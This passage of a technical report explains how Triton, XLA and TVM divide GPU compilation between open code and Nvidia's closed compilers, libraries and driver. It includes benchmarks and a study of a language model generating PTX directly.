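In January 2026 Nvidia presented a way for its tools to take over from Triton much earlier in compilation. Nvidia's *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton* describes a converter from Triton's operations to CUDA Tile IR, the virtual instruction set for Nvidia's closed tile compiler, tileiras. A Triton kernel already describes operations on whole tiles, so the converter can skip the stages in which Triton spreads each tile across threads. The programmer enables this path by setting `ENABLE_TILE=1`, and tileiras completes the compilation from Tile IR.

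According to Nvidia's *Triton TileIR Optimization*, a guide for AI coding agents, TileIR changes the settings that Triton programmers normally control. The number of warps, previously a strict instruction, has no effect, and the number of pipeline stages, also previously strict, is now a hint. Programmers gain a new setting, occupancy, which influences how many tiles a processor works on at once.

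| Decision | Through PTX | Through CUDA Tile IR |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and tile sizes | Programmer or autotuner | Programmer or autotuner |
| Warps per tile | Programmer or autotuner | Nvidia's compiler |
| Layout of data across threads | Triton's open compiler | Nvidia's compiler |
| Pipelining | Triton's open compiler, to the depth the programmer sets | Nvidia's compiler, with the programmer's depth as a hint |
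| Tensor Core instructions | Triton's open compiler | Nvidia's compiler |
| Registers and instruction timing | ptxas | Nvidia's compiler |

Nvidia's compiler takes over every decision in the table except the algorithm and the tile sizes. Triton users would get support for new Tensor Cores without waiting for Triton's developers to write it, which is a benefit after the trouble with the Spark. But they would no longer be able to inspect or correct those decisions.

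The Triton backend needs CUDA 13.1 or later, and Nvidia's guide still limits it to Blackwell GPUs, even though Nvidia's tile platform as a whole supports more chips. Nvidia lists Ampere and Ada alongside Blackwell for the platform, and the C++ version of tile programming in CUDA 13.3 also targets Hopper.

Measurements of the Triton backend itself are lacking. Nvidia's guide lists expected gains of 1.2 to 2 times for matrix multiplication and attention and 2 to 5 times for normalisation, but it includes no tests to support them. The closest evidence is for cuTile, Nvidia's Python language for tile kernels, which uses the same tileiras compiler.

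*Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (Yadav, Zhao and Kumar, 2026) compares cuTile with ordinary Triton. On a B200, a data-centre Blackwell chip, cuTile was 10 to 16 percent slower than Triton for square matrix multiplications but 1.92 times as fast for attention over sequences of 4,096 tokens. The same cuTile attention kernel was 38 percent slower than Triton on an RTX PRO 6000, which is also a Blackwell chip. This difference suggests that Nvidia had so far tuned the cuTile compiler mainly for the B200.

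In *TileBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested later versions of Triton and cuTile on a wider range of work. They wrote 45 operations in each language using the same algorithms, tuned both versions and timed them on a B200. On average, Triton was 2.02 times as fast as PyTorch's standard versions and cuTile was 1.58 times as fast. cuTile did best on a small group of kernels that use the Tensor Cores heavily, while Triton led on many that spend most of their time moving data. Normalisation tends to spend most of its time moving data, so the 2 to 5 times gain Nvidia expects there looks optimistic. This evidence is indirect, though, because the code Triton's converter produces may suit tileiras better or worse than cuTile's does.

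Few Triton users are likely to depend on this route for now. Nvidia introduced it as an incubator project in a separate repository under Triton's organisation, which might be merged later. It warned that some operations were unsupported and that kernels that compute a pointer for every element could run slowly. The Triton 3.7 release notes do not list the route among the new features, and programmers who want it must install a separate package, nvtriton, instead of the ordinary one.

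Nvidia publishes a specification of CUDA Tile IR, so others can write compilers for it. For a thesis at Leiden University, Schaap built one whose x86 code performs about as well as handwritten C++. But Schaap notes that the only compiler from Tile IR to Nvidia's GPUs is proprietary.

### A language model in place of Triton's compiler

The Tile IR backend replaces Triton's middle stages with closed code. Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) replaced them with a language model in *AI as a Compiler*. Their Triton AI Compiler gives GPT-6 Astra the source of a Triton kernel and asks for PTX, with no Triton GPU IR or LLVM IR in between. The PTX must accept the same arguments and run with the same number of threads as the original, so that a program can use either one.

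The system assembles each attempt, checks it for memory errors, compares its results with those of the Triton kernel and times it. Some test inputs provoke overflow and loss of precision. The model then receives the timings and profiling data, identifies what is slowing the kernel down and plans a change. Several copies of the model try to make the change, and the fastest correct kernel becomes the starting point for the next round. The rounds continue until the budget runs out.

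Costa and colleagues tested twelve common kernels on Ada, Hopper and Blackwell chips. They compared the model's PTX with autotuned Triton 3.6.0 kernels, which they improved by hand where they could, making this a tougher comparison than usual. The model's PTX ran at 0.83 to 2.23 times the speed of Triton's. Simple element-by-element functions, which had little room for improvement, ran within about 1 percent of Triton's speed. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, ran 1.08 to 1.29 times as fast as Triton's version, and convolution 1.17 to 2.23 times as fast.

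Matrix multiplication gave the most mixed results. With 16-bit numbers, the model matched Triton on the Ada and Blackwell chips but reached only 0.83 times its speed on the H100. With 8-bit numbers on the same H100, it was 1.61 times as fast because it used larger tiles, fewer synchronisation points and a more efficient way of writing out the result. On ten more kernels from recent research papers, all run on a B200, speedups ranged from 0.97 to 3.34 times. The largest gain came from a kernel with weights packed into single bits, which the model unpacked directly into the format the Tensor Cores use.

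Both versions of each kernel were PTX and went through Nvidia's assembler, ptxas, so these gains came from the open half of the pipeline. On the B200, a version of the FlashAttention kernel became 1.37 times as fast with no change to any Nvidia software. At least for some kernels, then, Triton's own compiler leaves more speed unused than He and Yoneki recovered by reordering ptxas's output, although they worked on older chips and other kernels.

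The method is slow and somewhat unpredictable compared with an ordinary compiler, which takes milliseconds and gives the same output each time. Model fees are mostly under $1.50 for element-by-element kernels and about $5 to $12 for convolutions and matrix multiplications. In five runs on one convolution, the best result ranged from 1.71 to 2.23 times Triton's speed. A company that runs a kernel millions of times would hardly notice the cost, but a researcher who changes the kernel every few minutes would still want Triton.

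Correctness is the harder problem, since testing on random inputs can miss errors. Costa and colleagues also used Volta, a program that proves two PTX kernels equivalent. When they required such a proof for every attempt, the model could not use the newer instructions that Volta did not cover, and its matrix multiplication on the B200 fell from 1.03 to 0.24 times Triton's speed. After extending Volta, they could verify the unrestricted versions of six of the ten research kernels and all the common kernels except softmax and a sum. Volta treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, so the proofs do not cover rounding. The proofs also cover only the PTX, so they would miss any error that ptxas introduced afterwards.

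*PTXBench* (2026) found much less success with a different task and an earlier model. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote kernels both in Triton and in CUDA with embedded PTX. On an H100, its best Triton and CUDA matrix multiplications were almost equally fast. On a B200, its best Triton kernel for the backward pass of attention reached 0.514 times the reference speed, and its best CUDA kernel reached 0.198 times. For the variant in which each token attends only to earlier ones, it produced no correct CUDA kernel. One suggested reason is that its training data contained far less code for the newer chip.

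The two results are compatible if the ability is recent, and Costa and colleagues have some evidence that it is. On 16-bit matrix multiplication, GPT-5.4's code ran at 0.73 times Triton's speed, GPT-5.5's at 0.87, and the strongest GPT-5.6 model's at 0.97. GPT-6 Astra was the first to match Triton. Their model also had Nvidia's PTX documentation and an assembler that reported its mistakes. Anyone who wanted a model to write SASS in the same way, bypassing ptxas, would first have to supply similar documentation and an assembler, since Nvidia publishes neither for SASS.

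## How XLA divides work between its own code and Nvidia's libraries

According to OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Emitters*, XLA can handle an operation in three ways. It can call a library such as cuBLAS or cuDNN, pass the operation to Triton, or generate LLVM IR with its own emitters, the parts of XLA that write kernel code. The Triton and emitter routes need Nvidia's assembler, while library kernels are normally already compiled.

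### What happens to `-((a @ b) * 0.125)`

OpenXLA's overview follows this JAX expression through the compiler. Here `a` is a 1,024 × 512 matrix of 8-bit integers, and `b` is a 512 × 2,048 matrix in bf16, a 16-bit floating-point format. JAX turns the expression into a graph, and XLA stores the graph in its own format, HLO. In simplified notation, the graph is:

```
a16     = convert(a)                int8 -> bf16
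product = dot(a16, b)               1024x2048 result
scale   = broadcast(0.125)
scaled  = multiply(product, scale)
result  = negate(scaled)
```

XLA then rewrites the graph in a fixed order, which OpenXLA's *From HLO to Thunks* sets out. If the program uses several GPUs, XLA first splits the arrays among them and adds the necessary communication. It then simplifies the graph and chooses how to lay out each array in memory, for example row by row or column by column. Nvidia's libraries influence this choice, because XLA starts from the layouts that cuBLAS and cuDNN expect and extends them to neighbouring operations. Next, XLA groups matrix multiplications into Triton fusions or rewrites them as library calls. After that, it fuses most of the remaining operations, guided by a cost model.

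In the example, all five operations end up in one fusion, which XLA always compiles to exactly one kernel. The final program records the route in a small block of settings attached to the fusion:

| Setting | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `kind` | `__triton_gemm` | Triton generates the kernel |
| `block_m`, `block_n` | 64, 64 | Rows and columns of the result in each tile |
| `block_k` | 64 | Length of each step along the shared dimension |
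| `split_k` | 1 | The kernel does not divide the shared dimension into separate parts |
| `num_stages` | 2 | Depth of the pipeline that loads data ahead of time |
| `num_warps` | 4 | Warps that share a tile |

OpenXLA printed these settings for much smaller matrices, 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, so a single tile covers the whole result. XLA might use other values for the full-size matrices.

The single kernel reduces memory traffic. At full size, `a` takes up 0.5 megabytes, `b` 2 and the result 4, so the fused kernel has to move at least 6.5 megabytes. cuBLAS doesn't multiply 8-bit integers by bf16 numbers, so the library route would need another kernel to convert `a` first. That kernel would read 0.5 megabytes and write 1, which cuBLAS would then read, bringing the total to 8.5. This assumes that XLA folds the 0.125 and the minus sign into the scaling factor that cuBLAS accepts. If a third kernel applied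 them instead, it would read and write the whole result again, bringing the total to 16.5 megabytes. OpenXLA describes the general trade-off similarly, saying that Nvidia's libraries have proven speed but often rule out complex fusions.

The final program records the other routes differently. A library call appears as a "custom call" that names the library routine. For a cuBLAS multiplication, the call's settings can include the number of the algorithm to use, according to an older copy of the XLA source file `backend_configs.proto`. The number has meaning only within cuBLAS, so a reader of the program can't tell from it what the algorithm does. A fusion for XLA's own emitters has a label such as `kLoop`.

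| Route | Typical work | Closed Nvidia software it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Library call | Plain matrix multiplications, convolutions, attention | cuBLAS or cuDNN, and the driver |
| Triton | Fusions that contain a matrix multiplication | The assembler and the driver |
| XLA's emitters | Element-by-element arithmetic, transposes, sums | The assembler and the driver |

The division of work between Triton and the emitters has changed. In late 2024 XLA by default gave Triton only fusions around matrix multiplications, according to the code change *[XLA:GPU] Add a flag to create new Triton fusions in Priority Fusion*. OpenXLA now describes Triton as also handling softmax and layer normalisation. XLA can also match parts of a program to handwritten kernels that its developers compiled in advance, some from Nvidia's CUTLASS templates.

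### Kernels from XLA's own emitters

XLA has seven types of emitter. It picks one based on the fusion's most important operation, which the developers call the hero. For example, XLA uses the transpose emitter for a transpose that needs the GPU's fast shared memory, and the loop emitter for a fusion with no special hero.

OpenXLA demonstrates the loop emitter on GELU, a function that language models apply separately to each number in an array. The example array has 6 × 512 × 4,096 numbers, or about 12.6 million. XLA assigns four neighbouring numbers to each thread, puts 128 threads in a block and launches 24,576 blocks, which cover the array exactly. It then turns the loop into straight-line code that loads four numbers at once, does the arithmetic and stores four results.

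All of this happens in open code except the hyperbolic tangent in GELU, which the LLVM IR computes by calling `__nv_tanhf`, a routine from Nvidia's libdevice. Triton has the same small dependence on libdevice.

### How XLA chooses between a library and generated code

XLA's autotuner can time library calls and generated kernels in the same search. OpenXLA asks contributors to give each backend one function that lists the configurations it supports for an operation and another that returns a default. For a matrix multiplication, Triton might list several tile sizes and cuBLAS several numbered algorithms. TensorFlow's *[XLA:GPU] Don't fail Autotuner::GetSupportedConfigs if one of the backend fails*, a change from October 2025, lets the search continue when one backend fails to return its list.

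XLA also checks the candidates' results. In OpenXLA's options file from about January 2025, the default autotuning level is 4. At this level, XLA fills the output arrays with random numbers before a test so that results left over from an earlier test cannot be mistaken for correct ones. It compares the results and checks for reads or writes outside the arrays. Another option makes XLA discard kernels that spill registers.

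OpenXLA's *XLA Tooling* shows a record from one such search, for multiplying a 16 × 51 matrix by a 51 × 16 matrix on an Ampere GPU. The fastest option was a Triton kernel with 32 × 32 tiles, which took 31,744 nanoseconds. The record lists the chip, its clock speed and its memory bandwidth, because the fastest option on one GPU may be slow on another. OpenXLA's *Persisted autotuning (GPU only)* explains that searches can take a long time in programs with many fusions, so users can save the results and load them later. The saved results should come from the same type of GPU. A developer who compiles on a machine without a GPU must either load saved results or turn autotuning off.

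The same JAX program can call cuBLAS on one chip and use Triton on another, or switch between them after an upgrade of XLA or cuBLAS. A user who needs identical results from run to run can set an option that disables autotuning, but the program may still call Nvidia's libraries.

### Turning the library routes off

The 2025 options file contains several settings that steer work away from cuBLAS and cuDNN:

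| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `xla_gpu_triton_gemm_any=true` | Creates a Triton fusion for every matrix multiplication that this route supports |
| `xla_gpu_cublas_fallback=false` | Stops the autotuner from going back to cuBLAS when cuBLAS is faster |
| `xla_gpu_cudnn_gemm_fusion_level=0` | Removes cuDNN from the candidates for matrix multiplication |
| `xla_gpu_enable_cudnn_fmha=false` | Stops XLA from recognising attention and giving it to cuDNN |
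| `xla_gpu_enable_cudnn_layer_norm=false` | Does the same for layer normalisation |

OpenXLA does not promise to keep these settings between versions. Its August 2026 guide to flags still lists `xla_gpu_enable_triton_gemm`, which turns the Triton route on or off.

Even with all five settings, some work may stay with the libraries. The first setting applies only to multiplications that the Triton route supports, and none of the five covers convolutions, which matters little for most language models but a great deal for many image models. A programmer can also request cuDNN directly in JAX's attention function, whatever XLA would have chosen. XLA uses its own emitters, rather than cuBLAS or Triton, for matrix multiplications below a certain size, and the user can change this threshold. A very high threshold would in principle send every multiplication to these emitters, but they are designed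 for simpler operations and would probably be very slow.

The speed a user loses by turning off Nvidia's libraries is harder to establish. Removing cuBLAS from the autotuner's search cannot make a matrix multiplication faster, apart from cases where the autotuner mistimed the kernels, because it already picks Triton wherever Triton is faster. The loss on each operation depends on how much slower Triton is than cuBLAS. OpenXLA reports that, with well-chosen tiles, Triton's kernels come close to the hardware's limit on Ampere chips. It makes no such statement about Hopper or Blackwell, and XLA's 2025 options file has a setting to turn on Triton's Hopper features, which XLA had disabled. Turning off the libraries may therefore have slowed programs more on newer chips, at least at that time.

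JAX's *GPU performance tips* recommended `xla_gpu_triton_gemm_any` in October 2023 as one of several settings that could make programs faster. This is evidence that Triton was competitive with cuBLAS, but it does not show that users could do without cuBLAS, because the guide did not recommend turning off the cuBLAS fallback.

Attention is probably the larger loss. When cuDNN handles attention, a single fused kernel can compute the scores between tokens and use them straight away. An unfused version writes the full table of scores to main memory. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens, the table has about 67 million entries, or 134 megabytes in a 16-bit format, for each attention head in each layer. Nvidia's *Tips for High-Performance LLMs with JAX and XLA* reports that MaxText, a JAX program for training language models, unintentionally falls back to unfused attention on Blackwell chips because the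 cuDNN route did not support its type of attention mask there. Nvidia warns that this "may reduce performance" and suggests another mask, but gives no figure for the slowdown.

XLA's own code can sometimes replace a closed Nvidia library that fails. The newsletter Weekly Project News summarised a bug report about JAX 0.7.2 in which attention through cuDNN failed on CUDA 13 on several GPU models, with an error about no valid execution plans. XLA's own implementation worked, and so did cuDNN on CUDA 12. Users who switched to XLA's implementation may have had slower attention and higher memory use.

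### From PTX to machine code

The Triton and emitter routes meet again at PTX, where the stages that XLA's command-line tool can print for an Nvidia chip also end. The 2025 options file shows four ways for XLA to get the PTX translated:

- XLA can run ptxas as a separate program, at its highest optimisation level unless the user turns optimisation off.
- It can call the nvPTXCompiler library.
- It can call the nvJitLink library.
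- It can give the PTX to the driver if it cannot find ptxas, but only if the user enables a setting with "unsafe" in its name.

The options file advises against compiling with the driver because it can use more memory or have bugs. Ozen, in *[mlir][gpu] Improving Cubin Serialization with ptxas Compiler*, moved MLIR from the driver's compiler to ptxas because the two did not always produce the same binary from the same PTX. A project that tests its kernels with one could ship a slightly different binary with the other.

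Running ptxas as a separate program causes trouble too. An early version of this code, TensorFlow's *asm compiler*, returned an error on Windows, and on other systems it could warn the user that the installed ptxas had known bugs. The program also has to find a suitable copy of ptxas on the user's machine, which is where it went wrong in the DGX Spark failures.

Mosaic GPU, a JAX compiler that gives programmers closer control of recent Nvidia chips, ran into the same problem. It compiles kernels written by hand in Pallas, JAX's kernel language, and originally used MLIR's standard pipeline, which starts ptxas as a separate program. According to JAX's *[Mosaic GPU] Use a custom pass to compile PTX to CUBIN*, a change from about August 2025, this "does not work reliably in all environments". JAX's developers did not name the environments, but they could plausibly include a container without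 ptxas or a server that forbids programs from starting others. The developers switched Mosaic GPU to XLA's "compilation providers", a common interface to the different forms of Nvidia's compiler. After the change, Mosaic GPU also no longer had to compile a kernel twice when a developer wanted to inspect the intermediate code.

Another reason to have a choice is that developers may want to compile a kernel before any GPU is available. The driver is a poor fit for this, since it compiles PTX only as part of loading it. Two later changes help developers compile in advance. In January 2026, JAX's *Decouple compilation and initialization in Mosaic GPU custom call* separated compiling a kernel from preparing it on a particular GPU. Soon afterwards, JAX's *[Mosaic GPU] Use existing CUDA compute capability whenever available* let the compiler get the chip's version without querying the chip.

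XLA's developers wanted several forms of the compiler for reliability, but all of them are closed Nvidia code. JAX's *Writing Mosaic GPU kernels with Pallas* even tells programmers to turn on ptxas's messages to find out whether their kernel spills registers. But the common interface would be useful to anyone who wrote a replacement for ptxas. They could probably add their compiler as another provider, and XLA could then use it for Triton fusions, its own emitters and Mosaic GPU without changing how any of these generates PTX. The replacement would not affect the kernels inside cuBLAS.

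### What a running program still needs

At the end of compilation, XLA has a list of steps that it calls thunks. One thunk may launch a generated kernel, another may call cuBLAS, and another may exchange data between GPUs. The program runs by going through the list, and this takes several more pieces of Nvidia software:

| Component | What XLA uses it for | Needed to train? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Loading kernels, allocating memory, launching work | Yes |
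| NCCL | Exchanging data between GPUs | Only with more than one GPU |
| CUDA graphs | Replaying a series of launches as one command | No, but training may be slower |
| NVSHMEM | Data transfers that a running kernel starts itself | No, for ordinary training |
| CUPTI | Collecting timing data for profilers | No |

JAX's installation guide describes NCCL as optional because a program on one GPU has no data to exchange with others, but this exemption is of little use for large models. Nvidia's tuning guide gives the example of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which has 32 layers of about 218 million weights each. In a 16-bit format, one layer takes 436 megabytes. If the GPUs split the weights among themselves to save memory, each GPU has to collect the missing parts of every layer before using it, assembling nearly 14 gigabytes of weights in one pass through the model. XLA normally uses NCCL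 for this. It can use the GPU's copying hardware instead for some direct transfers, but only between GPUs that a single process manages.

CUDA graphs save CPU time. Without them, the CPU has to issue a separate command for each kernel, and with many short kernels the GPU may finish before the next command arrives. XLA records suitable runs of thunks the first time they execute, then replays each run with one command. This feature is on by default, and a user can turn it off by setting `xla_gpu_enable_command_buffer` to an empty value. On the B200, Nvidia recommends recording only fusions and custom calls. CUDA graphs are part of Nvidia's CUDA software, but XLA still depends on Nvidia's driver when they are turned off.

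Nvidia's map of the JAX software lists NVSHMEM and CUPTI beside NCCL, but neither is essential to an ordinary training run. The requirements for JAX's CUDA 13 package do not include NVSHMEM, and CUPTI only supplies measurements to profilers, which help developers see why a training step is slow.

Users who turn off the library routes will usually still have the libraries installed. The CUDA 13 package of JAX requires cuDNN 9.8 or a later 9.x version, and JAX reports an error if the installed copy is too old. Users can skip this check, at the risk of errors or wrong results. OpenXLA's *Hermetic CUDA overview* explains that XLA's build system also downloads Nvidia's CUDA, cuDNN and NCCL packages. The build system accepts packages from other locations, so a developer could supply a substitute for cuDNN or NCCL. The substitute would have to provide the same functions in the same folder structure,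 and XLA's developers would not have tested it.

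## How TVM hands its generated code to Nvidia's compiler

Triton and XLA's own emitters produce PTX, and Nvidia's software handles the remaining compilation. TVM normally stops one stage earlier, generating each kernel as source code in CUDA C++, the language programmers use to write Nvidia GPU kernels by hand. Nvidia's C++ compiler then turns that source into PTX. By default, TVM therefore depends on more of Nvidia's compiler than Triton does, although it began as an attempt to do without vendor libraries.

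### From a graph to CUDA C++

TVM first fuses operations in the graph, then describes each kernel in an IR called TIR, which spells out the loops, arrays and threads. It separates the code for the CPU, which allocates memory and launches kernels, from the code for the GPU. According to Apache TVM's *Code Generation*, the CUDA generator then goes through the GPU code and prints C++ text for each expression and statement. For a 16-bit matrix multiplication, part of the result might look like this in simplified form:

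```
extern "C" __global__ void __launch_bounds__(128)
matmul_kernel(half* a, half* b, float* c) {
  __shared__ half a_tile[8192];
  __shared__ half b_tile[8192];
  ...
  for (int k = 0; k < 64; ++k) {
    ...                      // the threads copy in the next two tiles
    __syncthreads();
    nvcuda::wmma::mma_sync(acc[0], a_frag[0], b_frag[0], acc[0]);
    ...
  }
}
```

By this stage TVM has fixed the tile sizes, the number of threads, the data that goes into fast memory and the points where threads wait for each other. It leaves the exact Tensor Core instruction to Nvidia's compiler, which translates `mma_sync`, a function from one of Nvidia's header files, into PTX. TVM can also choose the instruction itself by embedding PTX in the C++, as the source file for Apache TVM's code generator, *codegen_cuda.cc*, shows. Even then, the generated code includes Nvidia's headers, for example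 for 16-bit and 8-bit number formats.

TVM can generate its C++ source on a computer with no CUDA software and save it for compilation elsewhere. A developer can also install a function that edits the source before Nvidia's compiler receives it. The handover is easier to inspect than Triton's because many GPU programmers already read C++.

### Two closed stages

By default, TVM compiles with nvcc, which it runs as a separate program. Setting `TVM_CUDA_COMPILE_MODE=nvrtc` switches it to NVRTC. According to Nvidia's *nvrtc*, this library accepts CUDA C++ as a string and returns PTX or a cubin without starting another program.

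The main benefit of NVRTC is that it compiles faster than nvcc. When Apache TVM added the setting, its developers timed both compilers on 13 small test kernels. nvcc took 213 to 343 milliseconds per kernel, and NVRTC took 21 to 51. The difference matters because TVM can compile many versions of a kernel while searching for a fast one. At a saving of about 0.19 seconds per version, a search that compiled 1,000 versions one after another would finish about three minutes sooner.

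Both compilers are closed-source. In the nvcc manual, Nvidia says that GPU code goes through "the proprietary NVIDIA compilers and assembler". Both work in two stages. The first parses the C++, optimises it and writes PTX, and the second assembles the PTX into machine code, as ptxas does. A developer may never see the boundary between the stages. For instance, Apache TVM's helper function *tvm_ffi.cpp.nvrtc.nvrtc_compile* takes CUDA C++ and returns a cubin. If TVM compiles only to PTX, the driver's compiler does the second stage when the program loads the kernel.

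An open replacement for ptxas would therefore help TVM less than it would help Triton. It would handle the second stage, but TVM's default route would still need Nvidia's C++ compiler for the first. Clang might be able to replace that compiler, since it also compiles CUDA C++, and TVM calls the compiler through a Python function that a developer could probably replace. But Clang would still need Nvidia's header files, and it would have to accept all the code TVM generates for the newest chips.

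### The route through LLVM

TVM has another target for Nvidia GPUs, `nvptx`, which avoids the closed C++ compiler. It converts TIR to LLVM IR, then produces PTX with LLVM's open backend, documented in the *User Guide for NVPTX Back-end*. This is much like the last open stage in Triton.

| Route | Code the open compiler writes | Who turns it into PTX | Who turns PTX into SASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVM, default CUDA target | CUDA C++ | Nvidia's C++ compiler | Nvidia's assembler or driver |
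| TVM, `nvptx` target | LLVM IR | LLVM | Nvidia's driver |
| Triton | LLVM IR | LLVM | ptxas |

TVM's developers keep both LLVM and source code generation because they suit different chips. Their documentation says LLVM produces better code and works best for CPUs, where TVM controls the whole compilation. Source code is more portable, since each chip maker supplies a compiler for its own language, and TVM can leave device-specific optimisations to that compiler. TVM also generates source code in Apple's Metal language and OpenCL.

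The second argument is weaker than it sounds for Nvidia chips, because Nvidia's software does much of the chip-specific work after PTX on either route, and Triton shows that PTX from LLVM can be very fast. Convenience may be the stronger reason to keep the CUDA route. TVM's developers can use Nvidia's headers and functions for new features instead of writing the equivalent LLVM code. Their recent work on Blackwell chips also produces CUDA C++, so switching to `nvptx` today might mean redoing part of it.

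### Calling a library instead

A developer can also tell TVM to use a vendor library for some operations. The project calls this Bring Your Own Codegen, and Apache TVM's *External Library Dispatch (BYOC)* follows it through a common pattern in neural networks: a matrix multiplication, the addition of a bias and an activation function. The activation here is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. TVM turns the three operations into one call:

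```
before:   lv0 = matmul(x, w)
          lv1 = add(lv0, bias)
          lv2 = relu(lv1)

after:    lv2 = call_dps_packed("fused_relax_matmul_cublas0", x, w, bias)
```

TVM starts by matching the graph against patterns that each library supports. cuBLAS has one pattern for a plain multiplication and another for this whole sequence. If several patterns fit, TVM uses the one its developers registered last, whereas XLA's autotuner times the alternatives. TVM also checks that cuBLAS supports the number format and shapes, and that the rest of the program doesn't need the intermediate results. In training, the program may keep the values from before the activation to compute gradients later. TVM then can't leave those values inside the library call and has to reject the match.

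Once a match passes these checks, TVM groups the three operations into a function. It labels the function with the library name `cublas` and the pattern name `cublas.matmul_bias_relu`. An optional step merges neighbouring groups for the same library so that TVM passes them on together.

The next stage is code generation, but TVM generates no GPU code for cuBLAS. It describes the group in JSON, a text format for structured data, and replaces the original operations with the call above. It then compiles the rest of the graph as usual.

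When the program runs, a small TVM module reads the description and calls the matching cuBLAS function. cuBLAS supplies the multiplication kernel, so TVM has no influence over the kernel's code.

TVM's current list of libraries for Nvidia GPUs has three entries:

- cuBLAS handles matrix multiplications, including ones with a bias and an activation.
- cuDNN handles convolutions and some forms of attention.
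- CUTLASS handles all of these operations and a few larger patterns, but its templates still have to go through Nvidia's C++ compiler.

The list does not include TensorRT, Nvidia's library for running trained models.

TVM uses Nvidia's closed math libraries only if the developer calls a function such as `partition_for_cublas`. Otherwise it generates its own matrix multiplications. XLA uses cuBLAS by default, and users who want to avoid it must change several settings. A TVM user can therefore do without Nvidia's libraries quite easily, but TVM's own kernels may be slower.

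### TIRx and Nvidia's own instructions

In June 2026, TVM's developers released TIRx, a language and compiler for writing fast kernels by hand, which they describe as the next generation of TVM's kernel layer. In the launch announcement, they argue that languages like Triton work well for established kernels, but that new chip features often arrive before a compiler can use them automatically (Apache TVM, 2026). TIRx therefore leaves more to the programmer, who decides which threads do what, where the data goes and when threads wait. A new chip feature first appears as an intrinsic, a function that stands for a single hardware operation. If programmers keep using an intrinsic in the same way, TVM's developers can build a reusable operation on top of it.

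MLC's *Introduction to TIRx*, part of an open course on GPU programming, includes an example in which TIRx generates CUDA C++ and NVRTC compiles it. The example is a small kernel for a B200 that multiplies a 128 × 64 matrix by the transpose of another to get a 128 × 128 result. The programmer names the PTX instruction `tcgen05.mma` and describes the matrices' layout in memory. Each instruction covers 16 steps of the shared dimension, so TIRx repeats it four times to cover all 64. The programmer also has to reserve the Tensor Cores' special memory, choose one thread to issue the instructions, wait for them to finish and copy out the result.

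TIRx depends heavily on Nvidia's instruction set. Apache TVM's *Direct PTX Instructions* contains a table of 506 entries, grouped into 101 families of PTX instructions that programmers can call by name. TIRx checks each call against this table, and developers can often support a new instruction by adding an entry. Other TIRx functions correspond to Nvidia's C++ functions. For example, Apache TVM's *CUDA C++/PTX intrinsics* shows an operation that exchanges values between threads becoming a call to `__shfl_xor_sync`.

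TIRx's programming model has moved closer to the hardware since the launch. In June, a programmer could write a general copy or multiplication and let the compiler choose the instruction. According to Apache TVM's current *Overview*, the programmer now selects the exact PTX instruction, and the compiler checks the operands and repeats the instruction over the tile. This gives experts more control but makes each kernel harder to port to other chips. The MLC example would not run even on Nvidia's DGX Spark, which lacks the `tcgen05` instructions. TIRx also supports Amazon's Trainium chips, but with a different set of operations.

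TVM's developers tested TIRx on a B200 in 54 configurations and compared each with the fastest suitable alternative. These included cuBLAS, the open GEMM library DeepGEMM and FlashAttention-4, a specialised attention kernel. Some of the results were:

| Operation | TIRx speed (TFLOPS) | Relative to the fastest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 multiplication, 8,192 × 8,192 matrices | 1,517 | 0.96 |
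| 16-bit (FP16) multiplication, same size | 1,404 | 0.95 |
| 8-bit multiplication, 4,096 × 4,096 × 7,168 | 2,895 | 0.99 |
| 4-bit multiplication, 8,192 × 8,192 matrices | 5,930 | At least 0.98 |
| Attention over 4,096 tokens, 32 heads, no causal mask | 1,340 | About 1 |

On these shapes, a TIRx user could give up cuBLAS and lose at most about 5 percent of the speed. Unlike TVM's 2018 tests of automatic search, these results come from kernels that experts wrote for one generation of chip. They show that a skilled programmer can replace the library, but they don't show that TVM will produce equally fast code for any model a user supplies.

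The kernels also don't reduce the dependence on Nvidia's compilers. According to Apache TVM's *Installation*, a user can write and inspect TIRx code with the ordinary TVM package, but needs Nvidia's driver and CUDA toolkit to compile and run the CUDA examples. Apache TVM's *CUDA Authoring and Support APIs* describes optional functions that use Nvidia's NVSHMEM library to transfer data between GPUs and an Nvidia profiling tool to record a kernel's timing.

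### The Vulkan route

TVM can also run code on an Nvidia GPU without CUDA by using Vulkan, an open standard for graphics and general computation on GPUs. TVM's Vulkan target produces SPIR-V, a standard IR that the Vulkan driver on the user's machine compiles for the chip. This route needs neither nvcc nor NVRTC, and it doesn't produce PTX.

The driver determines how much of Nvidia's software TVM's Vulkan route avoids. With Nvidia's Vulkan driver, a closed compiler still produces the machine code. A user can instead install NVK, an open-source Vulkan driver for Nvidia GPUs, which can use the open compiler NAK. TVM could then compile a model to SASS without a closed compiler, although recent GPUs would still need Nvidia's signed GSP firmware. Neither Triton nor XLA has a comparable Vulkan route.

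No one appears to have published measurements of a TVM-compiled model on NVK. The nearest test used llama.cpp, which has its own Vulkan kernels. In *ramalama/mesa*, the NVK developer airlied (2025) describes running an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an RTX 5080 and an RTX 6000 Ada. NVK was "starting from a fair way behind", having only just gained basic support for cooperative matrices, the Vulkan feature that lets programs use Tensor Cores. Nvidia's closed Vulkan driver was also slower than CUDA. One reason, according to an Nvidia engineer cited by airlied, is that CUDA programs can use CUDA graphs.

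NVK improved quickly in a narrower test, a small matrix multiplication benchmark reported in *Cooperative Matrix in NVK* (Herbst, 2025). It began at 20 percent of the speed of Nvidia's driver, and by September 2025 it had reached up to 70 percent in its main version and up to 92 percent in a development branch. These are best cases for a single operation. A whole model could fall further behind because it also has to move data, run other kernels and wait between them. TVM would benefit from this progress only if the SPIR-V it generated used cooperative matrices.

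A developer who chose Vulkan would also lose cuBLAS, cuDNN and NCCL, which all work through CUDA. TVM can generate kernels to replace cuBLAS and cuDNN, but NCCL, which matters for large training runs, would be harder to replace.

### Training with TVM

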